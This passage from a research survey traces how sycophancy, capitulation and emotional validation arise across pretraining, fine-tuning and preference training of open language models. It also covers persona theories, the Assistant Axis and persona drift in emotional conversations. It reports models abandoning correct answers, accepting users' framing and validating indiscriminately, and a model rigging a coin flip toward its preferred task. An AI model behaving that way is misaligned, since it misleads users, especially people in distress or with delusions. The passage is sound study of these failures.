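The jump reflects two changes over those 2,000 steps of mid-training. The rate at which the model dropped its verdict after an opposing opinion rose from about 70% to 91%, while the rate after an idle remark fell from 46% to about 32%. The model's deference barely changed when it was given a single message and had no earlier answer to drop. One plausible explanation is that the instruction data taught the model how exchanges between a user and an assistant go, including that the assistant comes round to the user's view. Huang and Cai do not claim a cause, because the data, the training objective and the length of training all changed together.

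Other lineages don't repeat the pattern. K2-Horizon 3.7B already deferred and capitulated at its first public checkpoint and showed no lasting trend over the next 52 checkpoints. Apertus v1 8B's pretraining mix also contains instruction-style text, but the model stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 only at supervised fine-tuning. Assistant-like text in the corpus is therefore not enough by itself to produce the jump, and its quantity, format or timing may matter.

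Post-training could raise or lower the measure. The median change between base and released model was 0.11 across 29 lineages, so in most of them post-training adjusted an existing tendency. OLMo 3 7B Instruct ended up less prone to capitulate than the base model, while OLMo 3 7B Think, trained to reason before answering, ended up more prone to it.

### Which questions a model yields on

Averages hide a difference that matters more for the imitation explanation. Two models can yield equally often and yield on different questions. Huang and Cai therefore recorded, for each of 240 short moral accounts, how much more often a model dropped its verdict under pressure than without it. They then asked how well an earlier checkpoint's record predicts the released model's:

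I = 1 − (prediction error using the earlier checkpoint's record) ÷ (prediction error without it)

Both predictions also use the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, since some verdicts are unstable even without it. The earlier record removes none of the remaining error if I is 0 and all of it if I is 1.

For models that went through supervised fine-tuning, the base model's record of yielding to a stated opinion gave a low I, at most 0.15 in the main comparisons. The same fine-tuned model's checkpoint after preference training gave 0.85 to 0.98. The best-scoring sibling, a model trained from the same base with a different recipe, reached at most 0.44.

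In the account of the peanut cookies baked for an allergic friend, for example, the chance that Hermes-3 dropped its planted verdict rose from 12% to 94% when it was given an opposing opinion. For Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct, it rose from 49% to 60%. Both models come from the Llama 3.1 8B base model.

Models built from the same base share few of their weak points, but they should share most of them if pretraining text fixed where a model is weak. Five versions of OLMo 3 7B are an exception. They went from the base to reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning, and for these the base's record scored between 0.33 and 0.94. Supervised fine-tuning therefore seems to overwrite the inherited pattern.

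Huang and Cai suggest that a developer with limited time can look for weak points in the model's previous checkpoint. For Tülu 3 70B, 90% of the accounts flagged that way were among the released model's most sensitive fifth, compared with 50% when they used a sibling model's list and 20% expected by chance.

Nobody has run this analysis on delusional or suicidal messages. If the pattern held there, two chatbots built from the same base model could accept quite different delusions, and testing the base model would reveal little about either.

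### Why the results for base models conflict

Yao and colleagues report that base models largely keep their answers when a user objects, but Huang and Cai report that most model families already give way before post-training. Yang and colleagues found that base models gave way more often than fine-tuned ones. The three experiments put different kinds of pressure on the models.

| Study | Answer the model has to keep | What the user says | Result for base models |
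|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Its own correct answer | A bare "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" | Dropped at most 20% of the time in nearly every group of questions |
| Huang and Cai | A verdict the researchers planted | A confident opinion on the other side | OLMo 3 7B dropped it 54 points more often than after an idle remark |
| Yang and colleagues | Its own correct answer | Rebuttals that escalate from simple disagreement to cited sources | Dropped 59% to 78% of the time |

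Huang and Cai plant both verdicts for every account, so one of the two usually goes against the model's own judgement. A model that drops that verdict may be returning to its own view rather than agreeing with the user. Subtracting the rate at which the model drops verdicts after an idle remark removes some of this effect, but a user's opposing opinion could still lead the model to drop a verdict that it was already likely to drop. Yao and colleagues avoid the problem by using only questions that the model got right unaided.

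The form of the objection matters at least as much. A rebuttal that gives reasons adds new evidence, and a model that treats claims as evidence should shift its prediction. In Yao and colleagues' data, the Llama 3.1 base model mostly kept its answer when the user simply objected, but adopted the user's alternative half the time when one was named.

Prompt format adds further variation, in no consistent direction. When Huang and Cai replaced plain speaker labels with each model's official chat layout, capitulation on factual claims fell from 0.39 to 0.26 in the OLMo 3 7B base model and rose from 0.06 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1's. Yao and colleagues found that the chat layout neither created nor removed the behaviours they measured. But when they labelled the speakers User and Assistant for OLMo 2's base model, it began to defer more to the professor than to the user, reversing the earlier order.

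These differences don't explain all of the disagreement. Yao and colleagues note that Genadi and colleagues saw base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandon their answers about half the time under a bare challenge, while Gupta and colleagues concluded that base models hardly ever do. In the data of De Marez and colleagues, smaller models abandon their answers more readily, which may explain part of that gap.

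### Base models that have read chatbots

The age of a base model also matters. PaLM and Anthropic's 2022 models predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Since then, web crawls have collected the chatbot transcripts that people post, and some developers have deliberately added assistant-style answers to their training data. A recent base model given a chat layout can predict a chatbot's reply because its training data contains many such replies.

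This can mislead a comparison between training stages. If preference training made ChatGPT agreeable, and another company's base model then learned from ChatGPT's posted answers, that base model would agree with users even before its own preference training. The later training might not make it any more agreeable. A researcher comparing its checkpoints would then wrongly conclude that preference training doesn't cause agreement, even though it made ChatGPT agreeable.

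The scores on Perez's test fit this explanation but don't prove it. Yang and colleagues found that three base models released since 2024, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, agreed with the user 71% to 72% of the time. OpenAI's davinci, a 2020 model more than twenty times as large, was near chance. Size can't explain why the smaller models agreed more. Chatbot text might, but so might the difference in scoring. Yang and colleagues had another model judge written answers and dropped the unclear ones, while the OpenAI rerun used answer probabilities.

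Older base models are better evidence of what models learn from human text alone, but their results conflict. Larger base models from Anthropic and in the PaLM family sided with the user, while OpenAI's did not. Early checkpoints of newer models offer some further evidence. Huang and Cai cite a study of OLMo 2 in which a suggested answer begins to sway the model within the first few billion tokens of pretraining, roughly a thousandth of its corpus. A model can probably learn that a letter in the prompt is likely to appear again without seeing any assistant text. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that merely mentioning an answer had at least half the effect of attributing it to a professor.

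That kind of deference is very different from a reply to someone in crisis. A model may have learned the answer to an exam question, and that knowledge helps it resist the user's view. When a man writes that his neighbours are signalling to him with their headlights, the model has no information about those neighbours. It has learned only that such signals are generally unlikely, and none of these experiments measured how firmly it holds to that or how far a month of reported sightings would push it. "Life is meaningless" is closer to the philosophy questions in Perez's test, which have no right answer to keep the model from agreeing. Telling a frightened person that their fear makes sense has no counterpart in the tests, because it isn't an answer to a question.

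## Emotional validation before and after fine-tuning

Exam questions can't show when a model starts telling people that their feelings make sense. ELEPHANT's advice questions come closer to showing this, and Yang and colleagues ran them on every released checkpoint of three small open models. The models are OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B from the Allen Institute for AI, and SmolLM3 3B from Hugging Face. Tülu 3 8B starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model.

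### The advice questions, stage by stage

Each checkpoint answered the 3,027 questions, and GPT-4o judged the answers by ELEPHANT's definitions. GPT-4o also judged the human answers again and found emotional validation in 19% of them (the original study found 22%) and framing acceptance in 63%. The models' figures below are also percentages of answers.

| Behaviour and model | Base, all replies | Base, coherent replies only | After fine-tuning | As released |
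|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, SmolLM3 | 22 | 37 | 80 | 74 |
| Validation, OLMo 3 | 26 | 47 | 84 | 89 |
| Validation, Tülu 3 | 30 | 44 | 65 | 61 |
| Framing accepted, SmolLM3 | 80 | 91 | 91 | 95 |
| Framing accepted, OLMo 3 | 86 | 94 | 90 | 82 |
| Framing accepted, Tülu 3 | 84 | 92 | 96 | 96 |

Across all replies, the base models validated users 3 to 11 percentage points more often than people did. Fine-tuning then added 35 points in Tülu 3 and about 58 in the other two. No later stage had a comparable effect, and each released model was within 6 points of its fine-tuned level. Hedged, indirect advice also became much more common with fine-tuning. People gave it in 19% of answers, the base models in 20% to 35%, and the fine-tuned models in 87% to 90%.

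Yang and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole where the community had blamed the poster. People comforted these posters 7% of the time, and the base models did so 5% to 10% of the time. After fine-tuning, the models comforted them in 56% to 74% of answers. The base models again often accepted the poster's framing, in 82% to 90% of answers, compared with 65% for people.

In OLMo 3, preference training then raised emotional validation of the blamed posters from 74% to 88% and cut framing acceptance from 88% to about 70%, close to the human rate. The same round of training can evidently make a model both warmer and more willing to question the user's story. This matters because framing acceptance was associated with failure in the simulated delusional conversations of Aquilina and colleagues, while emotional validation was not.

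When Yang and colleagues asked for only a verdict on each post, the base models' answers were nearly useless. SmolLM3's base model cleared the blamed poster 0.2% of the time and OLMo 3's 99.7%, so each almost always gave the same label whatever the post said. The released Tülu 3 was hardly better, clearing both narrators in 99.7% of pairs when given both sides of the same quarrel.

### Which base replies to count

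GPT-4o-mini screened the base models' replies and kept only those that were fluent and addressed the user's situation. It kept 31% of SmolLM3's replies to the advice questions, 36% of OLMo 3's and 48% of Llama 3.1's. On the r/AmITheAsshole posts, it kept 15% of OLMo 3's replies. Among the advice replies it kept, the validation rate was 37% for SmolLM3, 47% for OLMo 3 and 44% for Llama 3.1, about twice the human rate.

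Each way of counting has a bias. Replies that break down into repetition are unlikely to validate the user, so including them probably understates how often a base model validates when it does answer. But screening them out may favour warmth, because a judge looking for a response to the user's situation might well reject "End it", a fluent human answer in the set, and keep a sympathetic paragraph. Yang and colleagues give no figure for the human answers after the same screening, so the comparison is between screened model replies and unscreened human answers. The discarded replies were also not all gibberish, since the published rates imply that 15% to 17% of them validated the user, not far below the human rate.

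The choice matters a good deal for the imitation explanation. One way to see this is to ask how much of the fine-tuned model's excess over people was already there in the base model:

share already present = (base rate − human rate) ÷ (fine-tuned rate − human rate)

With every reply counted, the share is 4% for SmolLM3, 11% for OLMo 3 and 23% for Tülu 3. With only coherent replies counted, it is 29%, 43% and 54%.

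If the lower figures are correct, the base models learned roughly how often strangers comfort one another, as the calibration argument predicts, and fine-tuning produced nearly all of the excess. The imitation explanation would then be wrong about emotional validation, at least for everyday troubles. If the higher figures are correct, the imitation explanation is partly right. Something in the prompt would be leading the base model to imitate warmer writers than the average commenter, and fine-tuning would add to that warmth. Fine-tuning would still account for most of the excess in two of the three families and nearly half in the third.

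Assistant text in the training data may also partly explain the higher figures. OLMo 3's base model has the highest coherent rate, and Yang and colleagues list Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, written out as plain text, among the sources in its mid-training mix. SmolLM3's base checkpoint, which comes before its mid-training stage, has the lowest rate. With only three models, this ordering is weak evidence.

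Some of the jump could also come from a change of layout rather than from the fine-tuning answers, because the base models were prompted in a plain question-and-answer layout and the fine-tuned models in their own chat layout. SmolLM3's intermediate checkpoints don't help much. A branch specialised for long documents validated 61% of users before the main fine-tuning stage, but Yang and colleagues list no training data for it. The main mid-training checkpoint validated 16%, but it answered as reasoning notes, which makes its scores hard to compare.

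Framing acceptance is stronger evidence for pretraining as a cause, since it appears in the base models however it is counted. The base models weren't simply copying people, though. They accepted the user's framing 17 to 23 points more often than the human advisers did, and the rate was higher still among coherent replies. A likely reason is the "Question: … Answer: …" layout. Most web text in this form comes from help pages, quizzes and textbooks, where the answer almost never disputes the question, so a model that has learned the pattern well will accept a question as posed. If so, the habit comes from question-and-answer writing in the pretraining text, not from supportive writing. Klem and Peters also found that the GPT-4o judge seems to overcount framing acceptance, so the absolute rates may be too high for both people and models.

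### Opinions and facts under pressure

On the second benchmark, Perez's opinion test, the base models agreed with the user 71% to 72% of the time. After fine-tuning, agreement was 80% for OLMo 3, 85% for Tülu 3 and 92% for SmolLM3, which had already reached 96% during mid-training. Preference training then raised Tülu 3's agreement by 7 more points, mostly on philosophy questions, where fine-tuning had changed little.

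The third benchmark, SycEval, tests whether a model abandons a correct answer. For each correct answer, GPT-5.5 invented a plausible wrong one with false support, ranging up to a made-up journal article. The fine-tuned models abandoned correct answers less often than their base models, at 53% against 66% in SmolLM3, 61% against 78% in OLMo 3 and 51% against 59% in Tülu 3. In SmolLM3, though, the whole drop came during mid-training, which lowered the rate to 24.5%, and fine-tuning then more than doubled it. The overall rate fell at the stage where the models became more comforting only in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

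The overall rates combine the test's school maths and medicine questions, but the rates for the two subjects differ. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers that a model abandoned.

| Model | Maths, base | Maths, fine-tuned | Medicine, base | Medicine, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 66 | 37 | 66 | 86 |
| OLMo 3 | 77 | 47 | 84 | 87 |
| Tülu 3 | 55 | 28 | 61 | 80 |

All of the improvement was in maths. On medical questions, two of the three models became much easier to talk out of a correct answer, and OLMo 3 stayed about as easy as before. Part of the fall in the overall rate is also an artefact, because the test counts only questions that the model first answered correctly, and fine-tuning changed which questions those were. Judging from Tülu 3's overall rates, maths supplied about a third of the counted questions for its base model and over half after fine-tuning.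 With the base model's mix of questions, the fine-tuned model's overall rate would have been about 62%, slightly above the base model's 59%.

A model can check a disputed sum by redoing it, but it can't check a disputed medical fact that way, and a claim about what the neighbours are doing is even harder to check. If any result from this test carries over to conversations with vulnerable people, it is probably the medical one.

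Yang and colleagues use the three benchmarks to argue that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. In all nine comparisons (three models on three benchmarks), the fine-tuned checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. The emotional validation results support their argument, but the capitulation results depend on the test. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that OLMo 3 abandoned 12% of its correct answers after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. Yang and colleagues report 61% and 64% for the same two checkpoints. The lower figures come from multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer, and from challenges that mostly offered no argument. With rebuttals as strong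 as SycEval's, a model may already abandon its answers so often after fine-tuning that a further increase from preference training is hard to detect.

### Looking for the cause in the training data

Benchmarks at each stage show when a behaviour appears but not which training examples taught it. To investigate this, Yang and colleagues looked for a direction inside each model that corresponds to sycophancy, then measured how strongly the training data align with it.

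As a model reads, each of its layers adds to a long list of numbers, called activations, that represents the text so far. Yang and colleagues took 450 questions from the opinion test, each with a user who describes their beliefs and two lettered answers. They ran the model on every question twice, once with the letter that agrees with the user filled in and once with the other letter, and recorded the activations at that letter. Because the two versions are otherwise identical, subtracting one from the other leaves only what the answer changed:

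direction = average over questions of (activations with the agreeing letter − activations with the other letter)

To check that the model uses this direction, they added it to the activations as the model wrote. The prompts were 20 new requests for approval, including one from a user planning to propose during the vows at a best friend's wedding. GPT-4.1-mini scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Adding the direction raised SmolLM3's average from 23 to 50 and Tülu 3's from 22 to 42, and the replies stayed coherent. Random directions of the same size moved a model's average by at most 7 points. OLMo 3's average barely changed, from 27 to 28, though it reached 35 when they added the direction at another layer.

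The direction did less well in the check on multiple-choice questions. In SmolLM3, a strong push along it lowered the average probability of the user's preferred answer from 83% to 65%, because it moved the model towards "Agree" even where the user's own view called for "Disagree". The direction may therefore represent saying yes at least as much as siding with the user.

Finally, they passed samples of each training dataset through the model and scored every example:

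score = (average activations over the answer − average over all the training data) · direction

A positive score means that an example points along the direction more than the average training example does. Pretraining text scored lowest in all three model families. Fine-tuning data scored higher than preference data in Tülu 3 (0.014 against 0.001), lower in OLMo 3 (0.052 against 0.066), and the same in SmolLM3 (0.025 each). In every family, the four highest-scoring datasets were fine-tuning sets.

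OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset is a set of school maths problems about invented people. In a typical one, a beef farmer called Mr. Johnson doubts a news report about the weight of cattle and decides to weigh his own herd, and the answer works out the percentage change. SmolLM3's highest-scoring dataset consists of summaries, such as one reporting that "Michael is pleased with the progress". Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring examples tend to name people and use words like "glad" and "fun". It is hard to see how maths problems would teach a model to validate despair. The direction more likely picks up cheerful or personal wording along with whatever it represents about agreement.

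There are two more reasons for caution about the rankings. In Tülu 3, the final model's direction and the base model's direction ranked the datasets in almost unrelated orders (a rank correlation of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement), although in OLMo 3 the two orders nearly matched. The direction was also built entirely from letters that agree with opinions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that models handle agreement with a user's claim and praise of the user as separate behaviours. Comfort may be separate too, in which case the direction would miss it.

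In the three families' own preference data, the chosen answer outscored the rejected one by 0.020 to 0.025 on average. In a collection of Reddit replies that readers had voted on, the difference was only 0.006 to 0.010, and the preferred reply scored higher in just 52% or 53% of pairs. On this measure, the mostly model-written preference data select for the direction more strongly than Reddit users' votes do.

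### How fine-tuning examples could teach validation

The best evidence that fine-tuning can cause this kind of behaviour is an experiment on finished chatbots. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' answers to sound warmer while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations, then tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

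The warm models made about 7 percentage points more errors than the originals on plain questions. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 12 when the user also expressed an emotion. Sadness had the largest effect of the emotions tested. To test whether fine-tuning itself caused the extra errors, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained two of the models on the same conversations with cold, blunt answers. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

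Warmth and agreement are therefore harder to separate than the results from Aquilina and colleagues suggest. A comforting reply may do no harm in a single conversation, but training a model to comfort people can also make it agree more with their false beliefs. The experiment doesn't show where released chatbots got their warmth, since all five models had already been through post-training.

Yang and colleagues stress that models see many more examples in fine-tuning than in preference training, but Ibrahim and colleagues needed only 3,667 exchanges, seen twice, to change how five models behaved. If a few thousand consistently warm answers are enough, the total number of examples matters less than whether the answers to personal questions are consistent. OLMo 3's fine-tuning data contains 2.15 million examples, most of which have nothing to do with feelings. The sources listed in *Olmo 3*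 include large sets for maths, coding and software tool use, and about 302,000 prompts, or 14% of the total, from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Any requests for comfort are probably in the WildChat portion, which scored slightly below the average for fine-tuning data on the sycophancy direction.

The answers themselves are the more likely source of the validation. In these recipes, frontier chatbots wrote many of the answers, and a model trained to copy them learns their style as well as their facts. If those chatbots already comfort nearly everybody, the model can learn to do the same without anyone selecting for comfort. This would also explain why validation, hedging and a uniform tone appear together at this stage, since all three would be part of the copied style.

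Experiments on OLMo 3's preference data partly test this. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers alone, capitulation rose, but by less than half as much as when they trained it on the same answers paired with rejected ones. The preferred answers came largely from Qwen3-32B, which capitulates far more readily than the smaller model that wrote many of the rejected ones. Few of the answers visibly agreed with the user. So a model can pick up some of another model's habits by copying its ordinary-looking answers, though it picks up more from comparisons. Nobody seems to have run the same test for emotional validation.

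*The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025) tested models of up to 3 billion parameters that were fine-tuned on synthetic support dialogues for people with post-traumatic stress disorder. The fine-tuned models beat the untuned ones in 22 cases and lost in 26. One possible reason, which the study suggests but doesn't test, is that the synthetic dialogues taught the models to affirm too much.

Even if fine-tuning is the stage that matters, it may build on behaviour the model already has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. It ranks attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, by their effect on agreement. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late ones were the same in both models. The early heads that mattered most after tuning had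 more than twice the effect they had in the base model. This suggests that post-training strengthened existing mechanisms for agreement. The result is compatible with a weak form of the imitation explanation, in which the model learns to write as an agreeable person during pretraining and fine-tuning determines how often it does so.

### People in distress

All of Yang and colleagues' evidence on validation comes from everyday advice. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) comes closest to testing a base model on people in distress. It measures how often advice loses sight of what the user is trying to achieve. OLMo 2 7B's base model and its fine-tuned checkpoint each failed on 52.3% of the prompts in which the user is upset and also faces a practical constraint. Preference training cut the rate to 13.8%.

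This behaviour differs from validation, and a base model can lose track of the user's goal just by rambling. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that fine-tuning causes every problem. On these prompts, fine-tuning neither helped nor hurt, and preference training, which is often blamed, produced most of the improvement.

No published study appears to have tested a base model on delusional or suicidal messages. Existing tests use finished chatbots. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), for example, examines how eight instruction-tuned models respond when people disclose suicidal thoughts. Aquilina and colleagues included the released OLMo 3 7B in their delusional conversations, and it was one of the models that made far fewer attempts to steer the user towards help when the user expressed distress as part of a delusion.

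OLMo 3's base and fine-tuned checkpoints are public, so anyone could run those conversations on them. If the pattern from the advice questions held, the base model would accept the delusion in a flat tone, and fine-tuning would add the sympathy. The pattern could easily be different for rare beliefs. A base model might mock a man who thinks his neighbours are signalling to him with their headlights, or continue his story.

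## The Assistant as a supportive character inherited from text

Training on a few thousand warm answers changed the behaviour of Ibrahim and colleagues' five chatbots, probably because the models could already write as a warm, agreeable person. If so, the character comes from pretraining text, as the imitation explanation requires, and later training only selects it.

### The persona selection model

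Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea for Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model* and credit it to several earlier writers. They argue that a model learns to write as many different characters during pretraining, because predicting a novel or a forum thread requires some grasp of what each speaker believes and wants. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant. A person using a chatbot is mostly reading what that character says.

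Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. An example pairs a message x with an answer y, and training on it favours characters who would have answered x with y. For two candidate characters, A and B, this amounts to

odds of A over B after training = odds before × P(y | x, A) / P(y | x, B)

which applies the earlier mixture formula to training examples.

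A blunt character would rarely give Lambert's warm answer to the panicking presenter, so training on that answer makes a blunt Assistant less likely. But a careful clinician and a friend who agrees with everything might both say that panic is normal. If they are equally likely to say it, the likelihood ratio is 1, and training on the answer doesn't change their relative odds from pretraining. Thousands of such examples would make the Assistant reliably warm but wouldn't determine how it responds to a delusion. For that, a developer would need examples where the two characters would respond differently, such as a kind reply that asks why the headlights seem like a signal.

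Some of the evidence comes from training that had wider effects than its data would suggest. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, and said the United States had 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who uses those names probably lived then. A 2024 experiment by Templeton and colleagues is more relevant to validation. They found an internal feature that is strongly active on pretraining passages where people behave sycophantically, and strengthening it made the Assistant sycophantic too.

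*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that classifiers can also detect emotional content from a base model's activations as accurately as from its instruction-tuned version's, and presents this as direct support for the persona selection model. The support is limited, because a model that recognises a message as sad could just as easily reply curtly as comfortingly.

Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, acknowledges that the company trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically, but describes human-like behaviour in general as the default. Claude's warmth is therefore at least partly Anthropic's choice, however much of the character comes from web text.

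### Objections to the theory

On the forum LessWrong, a critic of *The persona selection model* argued that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. One of its main examples is a model that began expressing a wish to harm people after researchers trained it to write insecure code. Under the theory, this happened because malicious people write such code. The critic pointed out that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so a model that stayed friendly would also have seemed to confirm the theory. A co-author of the post replied that the training examples looked deliberate, since many opened up file permissions without being asked. The critic accepted that another example, involving bird names, was harder to explain away.

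The same objection applies to validation. The web contains people who comfort everyone and people who comfort no one, so the theory can explain any rate of validation after the fact. The theory is testable only if someone predicts beforehand how a particular set of training examples will change a chatbot's replies to a delusional user.

Another commenter doubted that GPT-4o fits the theory, because its "parasitic" interactions with some users may have no counterpart in the pretraining text, and suspected that the model had learned in post-training to maximise engagement. Marks and colleagues describe a mechanism, still hypothetical, that would reconcile the two views. A model trained for engagement might acquire a simple routine that tries out personas until one holds the user's attention. Every reply would still sound like a character from the corpus, but no character would have engagement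 as its goal. For a lonely or deluded user, the persona that holds attention could easily be the one that validates most.

There is also evidence that post-training does more than choose among characters. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about flipping a coin to decide between a task Claude tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The model made the coin land on the preferred task 88% of the time and on the other task 1% of the time, even though it was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's. Over many versions of the test, its base model gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

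*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how strongly 57 persona attributes, such as gender, affect a model's answers on three tasks. In OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender on all three tasks. The effects mostly kept the same direction across the models tested. This is consistent with pretraining supplying the associations and post-training changing their strength unevenly.

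Reinforcement learning may weaken the theory further. In the discussion of *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, an essay about future superintelligent systems, one participant argues that reasoning models outperform older ones because they do something other than simulate a person. Marks and colleagues accept that more post-training could make personas a poorer guide, but they saw no sign of this during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training.

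### A map of 275 characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the Assistant among the other characters a model can play. They used three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and 275 roles, ranging from consultant and tutor to ghost and oracle.

For each role, the researchers wrote five instructions to act the part and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model marked whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the model's activations over the replies that played the role, producing one or two "role vectors" for each role. They also recorded the activations when the model answered the same questions as itself rather than in a role.

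They then applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant lay at one end, and bards, ghosts and other theatrical or fantastical figures at the other. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the most extreme roles, the default Assistant was 0.03 from one end of this direction. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 0.27 from either end.

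From this they defined the Assistant Axis:

axis = average activations as the default Assistant − average of the vectors for fully played roles

A reply's position on the axis is its projection, which measures how far its activations point in that direction.

The axis does not measure warmth. In Qwen, the third direction had roles such as caregiver, counsellor and healer at one end and hackers and spies at the other, and the researchers tentatively labelled it empathetic to blunt. Qwen's Assistant was not close to either end. The traits closest to the default Assistant varied by model. Llama's included "patient", "generous" and "supportive", while Gemma's were calmer and more methodical. The supportive character in the imitation explanation therefore resembles Llama's Assistant more than Gemma's.

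### The same axis before post-training

To test whether post-training had created the axis, Lu and colleagues extracted it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of their base models. They prompted each base model with the start of a self-description, such as "My job is to", and collected 400 continuations at each steering strength.

Pushing towards the Assistant end produced more continuations that described supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant. Descriptions of a spiritual or religious purpose became significantly less common in both models. Pushing also made words like "friendly", "kind" and "helpful" more common in continuations of "I would describe myself as". Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters and acquires other associations, such as being an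 AI, in post-training.

This experiment is the best evidence that the supportive character predates the chatbot. But it shows how the models complete a self-description, and someone who calls himself a therapist on the web may be good or bad at the job. The axis also came from post-trained models, so the experiment shows what the axis represents in a base model, but not that a base model would adopt the character unprompted.

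Lu and colleagues also repeated the mapping in Gemma's base model, where each role's vector pointed in almost the same direction as its counterpart in the released model (cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 is an exact match). But the base model was reading replies that the released model had written, so the result shows that it represents the characters in the same way, but not whether it could also play them.

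### A sycophancy direction early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied when such directions form, using 17 checkpoints from OLMo 3 7B's pretraining and four traits: sycophancy, evil, impoliteness and humor. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex who had the trait or its opposite, and had the model continue an account of what Alex would do. They kept only coherent continuations that expressed the intended trait, then subtracted the average activations for one kind from those for the other.

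In OLMo 3 7B, a sycophancy direction appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, roughly 13 billion tokens. It may have formed earlier, but the model's text before then was too poor for the method to work. Adding directions from these early checkpoints to the released Instruct model still made its replies more sycophantic. The earliest directions were rough versions of the final ones, with a cosine similarity to them of about 0.3. In Apertus 8B, which has a different recipe and data mix, the directions already existed at the first public checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

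The direction concerns agreement with the user regardless of correctness. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues labelled the sycophantic continuations with ELEPHANT's categories, emotional validation was rare at every checkpoint. They attribute this partly to their prompts. The experiment shows that agreement originates early, but it provides little evidence about where comforting replies come from.

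### Having a character and playing it

A direction that changes a model's behaviour when researchers steer along it may have little influence otherwise. In the same experiment, an "evil" direction formed at least as quickly as the sycophantic one, and researchers could still steer the finished model along it. Yet released chatbots often side with the user and seldom recommend theft. Both traits were present early in pretraining, so early presence can't explain this difference.

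Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured how often a checkpoint expressed a trait when prompted to. This generally increased through pretraining, but it didn't track how strongly the trait's direction could steer the model. Some checkpoints that seldom expressed a trait when prompted contained directions as effective as those in later checkpoints. Preference training weakened the steering effect of the sycophantic and evil directions more than the other stages did, but this doesn't show that the model became less sycophantic without steering.

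*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found a similar gap between learning and behaviour in a model trained to acquire desired values from the first token of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, this model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the advantage appeared only after fine-tuning designed to bring the values out. If supportive writing works in the same way, a corpus full of it could make the finished chatbot warmer even if the base model's replies looked ordinary. That would be consistent with Yang and colleagues' results, where emotional validation rose mostly during supervised fine-tuning, but nobody has tested it by varying the amount of supportive text in the pretraining data.

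### Conversations that move a model off the Assistant

Lu and colleagues next tracked the three models over conversations of up to 15 turns. Another AI system played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They repeated the experiment with three different systems as the user, and people checked that the transcripts read naturally.

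The models stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved far towards the other end, whichever system played the user. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift.

Most of the movement followed the user's latest message rather than building up slowly. The meaning of that message alone predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply landed on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Requests for checklists, edits or technical explanations kept models near the Assistant. Emotional disclosures, such as a user's account of their hands shaking in a pottery class, moved them away, as did demands that the model describe its own experience. Gradual movement away from the Assistant is still possible in a long conversation, because the user's messages may themselves grow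 more intimate in response to the replies.

Moving away from the Assistant didn't always do harm. In a separate test, models given a role further from the Assistant answered harmful requests more often, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave many more harmful answers. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports a similar problem with fine-tuning, where distance along one main axis did not distinguish dangerous changes from harmless ones. A model's position on the Assistant Axis is therefore better treated as a warning sign than as a measure of harm.

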